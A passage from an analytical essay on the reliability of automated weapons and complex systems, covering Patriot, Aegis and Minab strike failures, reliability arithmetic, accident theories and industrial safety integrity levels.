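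Both figures are alarming, but one accident more or fewer would change Hawley's by nine percentage points. Both also measure accidents against the number of engagements. The Defense Science Board's task force instead emphasized the number of times Patriots observed friendly aircraft, which was so high that even very rare errors were likely to cause a shootdown at some point.

Suppose, for illustration, that Patriots made a million observations of friendly aircraft during the war. Two shootdowns would mean an error rate of two in a million. An army that wanted no more than one such shootdown per ten wars of that size, on average, would need a rate of one in ten million, which is twenty times lower.

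After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Wrongful engagements stopped, but so did all other Patriot launches. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get approval, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more of them. The new rule mostly replaced the error of firing on friendly aircraft with the risk of failing to fire on real missiles.

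### Correct data on the USS *Vincennes*

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer gave its operators wrong information, but fifteen years earlier an American warship had shot down an airliner even though the ship's computer had the right information.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that automates much of the tracking and classifying of targets and the matching of weapons to them. The crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on the radar screen. The ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the aircraft.

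Aegis recorded the plane as climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. Ding reviews several explanations for the mistake.

The official explanation for the crew's mistake was mainly psychological. Under stress, they interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. Later researchers have put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's height but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, says he fought for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s, to the point of "literally screaming" at his boss. He gave this account long after the disaster had made his side of the argument look good. Some operators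 may also have mistaken the aircraft's distance for its height. An approaching plane's distance falls even while it climbs, so they would have thought it was descending.

A reassigned track number may also explain why several people independently reported that the airliner was descending. The *Vincennes* was following it as track 4474, while another ship, USS *Sides*, had entered it as track 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and then given 4474 to a US Navy plane that was descending to land on an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the *Vincennes* crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This is a reconstruction, however, and the misreading of distance as height could explain at least some of the same reports.

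The explanations call for different remedies. A climb-or-descent indicator would have helped an operator who was reading the wrong column. But if the operator was looking at the wrong plane, the indicator would have correctly shown that plane descending, so an alert whenever the computer reassigned a track number would have been better protection.

The tests of Aegis were unlikely to reveal either problem. The General Accounting Office interviewed people about the testing before the shootdown happened, so its findings are less likely to be shaped by hindsight. It found that simulated threats came only from a predictable direction, and that crews could tell when an attack was about to start because other aircraft left the area. Such tests give crews practice at shooting down attackers but very little at judging whether they are under attack.

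### Missing data on the USS *Gettysburg*

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* also carried Aegis when it was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea in December 2024. In the early hours of 22 December, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet, but did not fire at it.

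The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length and together describe problems at almost every step.

The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The friend-or-foe equipment was failing on and off, in several ways. The crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. So the two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and were mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles.

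The people on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment wasn't working, and this probably did more damage than the fault itself. A crew can ignore a missing reply if it knows its equipment is broken, but will otherwise treat the missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

An earlier order to stop firing might have limited the harm. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain did not give one until almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

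The friend-or-foe problem affected more than one ship. According to TWZ, a Navy official told reporters that it was "across the board", and another said the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they think a superior is wrong), but no equipment fault.

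### Were these human errors?

Defenders of these weapons could argue that people made the fatal mistakes, so the machines are more reliable than the accidents suggest. Official investigators often came close to this view. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed the *Vincennes* shootdown on the crew, and the *Gettysburg*'s captain lost his command about a month after the shooting.

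Here is where each engagement first went wrong, and how good the machine's information was at that point.

| Incident | First step to go wrong | The machine's information | The decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification | Wrong: an aircraft labelled as a missile | The crew's, in about a minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tracking | Wrong: a track with no missile behind it | Automatic, after an order meant as preparation |
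| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Classification | Right, but hard to read and perhaps under a new number | The crew's, within about four minutes |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Tracking and friend-or-foe query | Incomplete, with faults that the watch didn't know about | The captain's |

The reply is fairly good for the *Vincennes*, whose crew could in principle have read the height correctly. It also has some merit for the *Gettysburg*, where a better crew might well have held its fire. The investigators found that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

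The case is much weaker for the Patriot. In both shootdowns the computer reported a missile where there was none, and the humans' mistake was to believe it or fail to stop it in time. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A weapon without a crew would have attacked the same two aircraft unless its designers had also fixed the misclassification and the false tracks.

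A more general problem with blaming the operators is that their errors are so predictable. General Michael Vane, a senior air-defence officer, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few people can stay vigilant through the boredom, and those who haven't followed the situation closely need time to understand it when the panic starts. Hawley argues that specialists can't predict when such errors will happen or how many there will be, but can predict very well what kind they will be. An error that different crews keep making in the same conditions is much like a systematic fault, so replacing the crew does little to prevent it.

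Operators can come to trust a reliable system too much. It is reasonable to trust a system that has been right the last thousand times, but the longer it goes without an error, the less reason operators see to check it and the less practice they get at checking. High reliability in ordinary conditions can therefore make people worse at catching rare failures. The Army made this problem worse by teaching Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that with a poorly trained crew, the Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

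Experts disagree about what to do. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted "more operator involvement and control" over the Patriot. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, because the operators had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He blames the way the armed forces buy software, which lets users try a system only when it is too late to redesign it. Ding's theory gives him a reason to look past the crews, as Hawley's profession gives him a reason to look at training and the design of controls. Official boards have biases too. Ding notes that the Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

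Hawley doesn't oppose automatic modes, because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm a crew that tried to supervise each shot. Operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, and he wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the Patriot. After 2003 the Army began to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but he reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

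### A human pilot over Kuwait

For comparison, a grim incident in 2026 gives some indication of how well people identify aircraft when they rely less on automation.

On 2 March, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early reports assumed that ground-launched missiles had hit the jets. By the next day that was no longer the leading theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting them down.

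*Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (The Daily Beast, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. Reuters could not verify this, according to *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, published by the Greek outlet Zougla. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service counts all three jets as friendly-fire losses.

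If the account of the lone pilot is right, he could have flown closer to look, which a missile crew on the ground cannot do. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to send a friend-or-foe query and, if no friendly answer comes back, identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot thought the shots had probably come from behind, from heat-seeking missiles. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian plane, but this seems to have happened three times in one morning.

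New Lines Magazine drew a warning about AI from the episode before anyone had publicly established the cause. If a pilot fired, the episode is poor evidence for that warning, but it shows that pilots, the alternative to an automated air defence, can also shoot down friendly aircraft.

Human error was only part of the cause, however. Kuwaiti radar had picked up the jets flying towards Kuwaiti forces, who were on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had also just been under attack and was expecting more, so the same pressure may have affected both groups.

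A fault in the Patriot's software can affect every battery that runs it, whereas one pilot's misjudgement doesn't necessarily lead others in his air force to make the same mistake. The reports from Kuwait don't show whether pilots make fewer such errors overall, because they don't include the number of friendly aircraft that Kuwaiti pilots had encountered without shooting.

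## How complexity changes the rate of failure

Simple arithmetic partly supports most people's expectation that a machine with more parts will fail more often, but it also shows how a designer can make a machine more reliable by adding parts.

### Parts that must all work

Suppose a machine works only if every one of its n parts works, and the parts fail independently of each other. Engineers call this a series system. If r₁ is the probability that part 1 works, and so on, the machine's reliability is

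R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Here is what that gives when each part works 999 times in 1,000, along with the number of possible pairs of parts.

| Parts | Chance that all of them work | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 499,500 |

A machine that needs all 1,000 of its parts to work, each with a reliability of 0.999, fails nearly two times in three. To raise the machine's own reliability to 0.999, its maker would need parts that fail only about once in a million uses. Some parts are that reliable, which is why a phone with billions of transistors usually runs for years. The number of parts therefore says little about how often a machine will fail unless the reliability of each part is also known. Reliabilities multiply in the same way across steps that must all succeed, such as those an AI agent takes in a long task.

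The pairs matter because parts can disturb each other even when each one works. Each of n parts can pair with n − 1 others, and that counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten times as many parts gives about a hundred times as many pairs. (Trios are more numerous still: 100 parts can form 161,700 of them.)

In a real machine, most pairs of parts don't interact, and designers try to keep it that way. If they divide 100 parts into ten modules of ten, and let each module affect the others only through a single interface, the possible pairs fall from 4,950 to 495, with 45 inside each of the ten modules and 45 between modules. This works only if the modules are otherwise separate. Two modules with no connection on the design drawing may still share a power supply or overheat together.

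In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre relies on this kind of growth to argue for caution. He argues that a complex weapon has too many possible interactions, internally and with its surroundings, for anyone to verify its behaviour in all conditions. He allows that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled contexts. A landmine in an open field is simple enough to qualify, but it isn't used in such a context.

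### Spare parts and shared causes

Adding redundant parts lowers the rate of failure instead of raising it. Suppose a weapon has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails with probability p. If they fail independently, both fail with probability p². If p is 1 in 1,000, p² is 1 in a million.

Shared causes spoil this quickly. Let β be the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other channel. Then the chance of losing both is about

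βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, both channels will fail from a shared cause with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Independent failures add less than 1 in a million, so the pair fails about a hundred times as often as the independent calculation suggested. A third channel would barely help, because it would reduce only the independent part. The designer would do better to look for what the channels have in common.

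For a fault in the software, β is close to 1 if both channels run the same program. One remedy is to have a separate team write the program for each channel. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this remedy on a simplified missile-defence problem. Working separately, students wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable individually, but they failed on the same cases much more often than independent programs would. Different people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. The experiment shows that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently, but it used students and a small program, so it can't give a value of β for a weapon.

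Redundancy in a weapon can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. Suppose each of two channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real missile and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a false one. If either channel can launch an interceptor, the pair has a 1 in a million chance of missing a real missile but about a 2 in 1,000 chance of launching at a false one. If both must agree, these figures swap. With three channels and a majority vote, the chance of each error falls to about 3 in a million. All these figures assume that the channels fail independently.

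A shared cause can also make a whole fleet fail at once. Suppose an army has 500 identical drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning on any given day. If the malfunctions are independent, the army should expect one every two days on average, and five or more on the same day only about once in 16 years. Now suppose that all the malfunctions come from one software fault, which is triggered in every drone on the same day, one day in 1,000. The average is still one malfunction every two days, but all 500 drones malfunction together about once every three years. Scharre calls the worst case "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack friendly forces at once. He regards it as a new risk of autonomous weapons, because a person who must approve each attack can stop after the first bad one.

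### Do bigger programs have more faults?

Software has no parts that wear out, so the series formula doesn't apply to it directly. The usual measures are size in lines of code and fault density, the number of faults per thousand lines.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, studied two successive releases of an Ericsson telephone-switching system. A small share of the modules contained most of the faults that testers found, but those modules weren't simply the largest. Size predicted fault density poorly, and more elaborate measures of a module's complexity did little better than counting its lines of code.

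They also found that the modules with the most faults in testing tended to have very few in operation, while the modules that failed in operation had often shown few or no faults before release. Testers may have worked harder on some modules and so found and removed more faults there, or customers may have used some modules more than others. The data did not include enough about testing effort or use to decide between these explanations. Either way, a short list of known bugs gives a weapons buyer only weak evidence that a program is reliable, because testers may not have looked hard.

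Even if fault density doesn't rise with size, a large program has more faults in total than a small one. At one remaining fault per 1,000 lines, for example, a program of 5,000 lines has five faults and a program of five million lines has 5,000. But a single fault can cause a disaster, as one did at Dhahran.

The *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009), led by Daniel Dvorak of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found that the amount of software on spacecraft had grown roughly tenfold every ten years. It separates essential complexity, which the mission requires, from incidental complexity, which comes from choices that people could have made differently. Much of the essential complexity is worth having. A probe hours from Earth by radio needs more code to recover from a fault by itself, but that ability makes it more likely to survive. The study therefore mostly advised making engineers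 justify each requirement and consider early how much software it would need. Total software size includes both kinds of complexity, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular addition makes a system safer.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of complexity and accidents after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Linear interactions happen in an expected and visible order, while complex ones are unplanned and operators can't understand them at the time. A tightly coupled system lacks the slack that lets people pause and improvise in a loosely coupled one.

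| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

Perrow measures complexity by how hard a system's interactions are to follow, so a long assembly line with thousands of parts can still be simple. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have what he calls normal accidents, which may be rare but come from the nature of the system. Several small failures combine in a way that no one anticipated, and the result spreads before anyone understands it. Better management can't fully solve this, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control so that everyone reacts quickly and in the same way, while complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is going on and act on it.

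The two axes, complexity and coupling, fit autonomous weapons quite well. Scharre says that control over such a weapon depends on whether its operator can predict what it will do and correct it if the prediction is wrong. Complexity makes the weapon harder to predict, and tight coupling makes it harder to correct. The damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone stops it.

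Scharre also writes that failures in complex systems are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon". That is true, but it doesn't distinguish complex systems from simpler ones such as lifts, which also fail eventually. For a weapon, it matters whether failure takes a week or ten thousand years.

Perrow argued that each safety device is another component that can interact with the rest of the system, so beyond some point extra safeguards may cause as many accidents as they prevent. The standby order that led a Patriot to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003 is a good example. But many safeguards work, and Perrow gave no measure of complexity that an engineer could use to predict where that point lies.

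### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers based at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous, complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short moving deck, often at night. According to *Machine Failing*, this school attributes the safety record to deference to expertise, a habit of learning from failures, and structures that let authority move between the centre and the front line as conditions change. Experienced front-line staff may even bypass some official procedures to keep a system safe.

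The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has perhaps the best record. The Navy created it after USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 people on board. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let the submarine surface after flooding. Builders must document the material and workmanship of each part, and inspectors who don't answer to the builders check the documents. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received its SUBSAFE certification.

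Submarine design and other things also improved over the same period, so the programme wasn't the only cause of the improvement. SUBSAFE is also deliberately narrow in scope and doesn't cover navigation. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* ran into an undersea mountain at speed, and one sailor died. The hull held and the submarine surfaced, so the part of the system that SUBSAFE covered worked.

This success is hard to repeat in air defence. The water pressure at a given depth is known, but an enemy can change tactics. Submarine crews also dive routinely and carrier crews land aircraft constantly, so both get plenty of practice and quick feedback, while an air-defence crew may go years without firing at a real target. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), cites the Navy's Aegis crews as a counterexample because they carefully test and control the system's automatic settings. Their record is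 less convincing than SUBSAFE's. Auditors found in the 1980s that Aegis tests were too predictable, and in 2024 USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets while its identification equipment was failing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured high-reliability theory, since nuclear commanders had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. No American weapon caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many more close calls than outsiders had known about. He argued that the organisations often learned little from them, because officers had reasons to blame subordinates and to keep embarrassing incidents secret or describe them as successes.

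Sagan also found that redundancy could create danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup way to find out whether the Soviet Union had attacked the station. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time, just as they would have in an attack.

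The absence of an accidental detonation doesn't settle the argument. We would expect it if the commanders were extremely reliable, but even a risk of 1 per cent a year would leave a 64 per cent chance of no detonation over 45 years.

### Faults that come with the purchase

Both schools concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding argues that many accidents begin much earlier, when officials write the requirements and a contractor designs the software. Armed forces typically use a "waterfall" process, which moves through requirements, design, development, testing and deployment in order. Operators give their views near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

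Ding describes three ways in which this leads to accidents:

- Designers produce confusing controls. John Hawley said of one early Patriot interface that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.
- Developers don't find out how soldiers will really use the system, as with the assumption that no crew would run a Patriot for days without a restart.
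- Operators report a known problem too late for anyone to fix it properly.

Ding's naval example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Ding contrasts this with software that an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed in short cycles with its users. That software helped run the 2021 airlift from Kabul.

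According to Ding, the Dhahran failure fits neither of the older theories. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists already understood the fault, so the failure did not come from an unforeseeable combination of problems. A more careful project office would have told crews how many hours the system could safely run, so Ding goes too far in also thinking that better Army culture could not have prevented the failure.

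A bigger problem with Ding's theory is that three accidents and one success can illustrate how the waterfall method might cause accidents, but they can't show how much of the accident rate it explains. If the armed forces buy most of their software this way, investigators will find a waterfall process behind most accidents, and also behind most systems that never had one. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. That supports his emphasis on early design, though a decision can be relevant to safety without causing an accident.

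### How to tell the theories apart

The theories make different predictions when only one factor varies. Many navies use the Phalanx gun, for example. If accidents per hour in automatic mode differed several-fold between navies using the same version, the high-reliability school would have strong support, since the same machine would be failing at different rates in different organisations. If the rates were similar despite large differences in training and discipline, Perrow would look right. Researchers could test Ding's view by comparing systems of similar complexity in the same service, some with operators involved from the start and some without.

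Accident files offer an easier test. Perrow would expect investigators to find combinations of faults that nobody had thought of, while Ding would expect defects that somebody had already written down. The Patriot accidents support Ding's view, because testers had seen the system misclassify aircraft as missiles before the war. But any large programme produces thousands of written warnings, and after an accident it is easy to pick out the one that came true. A fair test would also count the warnings about faults that never hurt anyone.

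All of these comparisons need data on near-misses and hours of use as well as accidents. Sagan's history suggests that armed forces are least willing to share their records of near-misses.

### A missing link at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times. An earlier Bloomberg story put the total at nearly 200. The failure was in the system that chose the target. Nobody has suggested that the missiles malfunctioned, and a Tomahawk sent to a target that people have chosen is not an autonomous weapon.

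The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, and Just Security notes that the same block still contained naval buildings that were lawful targets. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

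At least one analyst had noticed changes at the site. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a June report by Bloomberg in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the missed warning. People familiar with the investigation said that the analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official database. Other people reviewed the building several times over the next few years, but none corrected the entry.

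The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years late. The Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies", yet the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats it as the authoritative source. According to the same Los Angeles Times report, MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. Because the lists share a source, anyone who checked one against the other could have repeated the same mistake.

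The count of pairs earlier in this section treats each connection between components as a possible source of trouble. At Minab, the trouble came from a missing connection. The analyst noticed the change and the tool stored the remark, but nothing carried it to the database, which returned the entry it held. A system with fewer connections is easier to understand, but it can also leave the people who choose targets without information that someone else already has.

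The scale of the attack made an error of this kind likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each of 1,000 entries on a target list had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be 37 per cent. There is no public figure for the real error rate, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places like Syria had proved to be 10 or 20 years old.

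Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Under military doctrine, an extra review of the intelligence behind each target is optional, though one former official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It isn't clear that such a review would have led to a warning. CNN reported in July that senior officers had "bypassed" warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, according to Common Dreams. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

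### What AI did at Minab

Centcom used the Maven Smart System, which is made by the American company Palantir and combines more than 150 data inputs for planning and commanding operations. The site was entered into Maven with the wrong label and was among the targets recommended for the first day. According to the Los Angeles Times' September report, people involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They also said that some staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

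In March, Albergotti (2026) gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts. They said the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error.

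These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to correct the entry, probably for years before Maven handled it, and the software then helped other people act on it quickly. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that humans kept the final decision on what to strike. Maven also uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents, but Albergotti doesn't report that Claude had any part in targeting the school.

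Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. That depends on what someone asks the software to examine, because a program that reads only the official database would repeat the database's mistake. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it missed or how many false alarms it raised.

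Each of the three theories of accidents explains part of this case. Perrow's fits badly, because the timetable tightened the coupling only at the end. For about seven years before that, anyone could have corrected the entry without time pressure. The high-reliability school would expect conduct like the cuts to the civilian-harm team and the reported dismissal of warnings to lead to accidents. Ding's theory fits both the late database and the staff's expectation of a check that the contractor says it never promised.

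The officials who described the probe blamed an accumulation of small failures, but United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime because the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon's report could show who reviewed the site, what Maven displayed to them and which warnings they had read. Pentagon investigators submitted it in April, but in October Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

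## How industrial automation reaches low failure rates

People who trust single-purpose machines often have factory machines in mind, and these have a good record. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade body, counts about 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories, and in the United States robots kill roughly two workers a year. Most of these robots cannot sense what is around them, as Murashov, Hearl and Howard (2016) noted, so a welding arm will not stop for a person in its path. Workers are safe mainly because engineers put safeguards between them and the robots.

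### A fence, a gate and a switch

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways someone could get hurt. According to BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems*, they then choose protective measures and decide how reliable each must be, based on how likely and how severe the accident it guards against would be. For a robot that welds car doors, the list of hazards is fairly short. The arm could hit someone, trap someone against a fixed object, drop a part, or restart while someone is clearing a jam. Having only one task helps keep the list short, because the arm follows the same path all day and the engineers know what stands around it.

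People can still miss hazards. In a report on an early robot-related death, CDC (1985) described a fixed pole inside the work area that could trap a person against the back of the moving robot. Neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger.

The next step is to define a safe state, a condition in which the machine can't hurt anyone. A robot arm is in a safe state when its power is off and its brakes are on. Other machines have a less satisfactory safe state. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights on when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but so many needed help at once that they appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff.

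The next safeguard is a fence, which keeps people away from a robot that can't detect them. The CDC thought the barrier in the case it examined was probably worse at stopping deliberate entry than accidental entry. Engineers therefore fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that cuts the robot's power when someone opens the gate. The switch should have its own circuit so that a fault in the robot's program can't disable it. Workers are also supposed to lock the main power switch off before they enter.

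The fence, the interlock and the lock are protective layers. As with redundant channels, their failure probabilities multiply if they are independent. ABB, an engineering company, gives the example of a distillation column in a chemical plant, which can burst and start a fire if it loses its cooling water. The cooling fails about once in ten years. Four measures each cut the risk tenfold, and a pressure relief valve fails one time in 100:

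0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ accidents a year.

An automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 brings this down to 10⁻⁹, or one accident in a billion years.

That figure can't be taken literally, because a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that stops the cooling pumps, could also disable some of the other layers. The relief valve is the most convincing layer because it needs neither power nor data. A spring holds it shut, and excess pressure pushes it open.

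### Four levels of safety integrity

Engineers also need a target for how often a protective function may fail. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from itemis, a software company.

| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
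|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Take the interlock on the robot's gate. Workers open the gate ten times a day, so the right-hand column applies. Suppose the hazard analysis calls for level 2, and the interlock fails dangerously (it no longer cuts the power) at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the robot runs for 6,000 hours a year, the expected number of such failures is

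5 × 10⁻⁷ × 6,000 = 0.003 a year,

or one in about 330 years.

Now suppose workers also lock the power off on 99 entries out of 100. A worker who does this won't notice a broken interlock, because the robot is already still when the gate opens. At ten entries a day, someone will skip the lock and walk in on a moving robot about ten days after the interlock fails. The extra layer only delays the dangerous entry, so it would be wrong to multiply again and expect one in 33,000 years.

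Regular testing restores most of the benefit. If somebody tests the interlock every morning, workers will enter only about five times on average between its failure and its discovery. The chance that a worker skips the lock on one of those entries is about 5 per cent, so a dangerous entry should happen about once every 6,700 years.

The SIL figures cover only random hardware faults. According to itemis, engineers can't meaningfully assign a probability to systematic faults. For these, the standard sets requirements at each level for how people develop the system. It also limits reliance on single components. The electronics manufacturer PR electronics says that under one of the standard's two routes to approval, a level 3 function must survive any one hardware fault and a level 4 function any two.

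### How often robots kill

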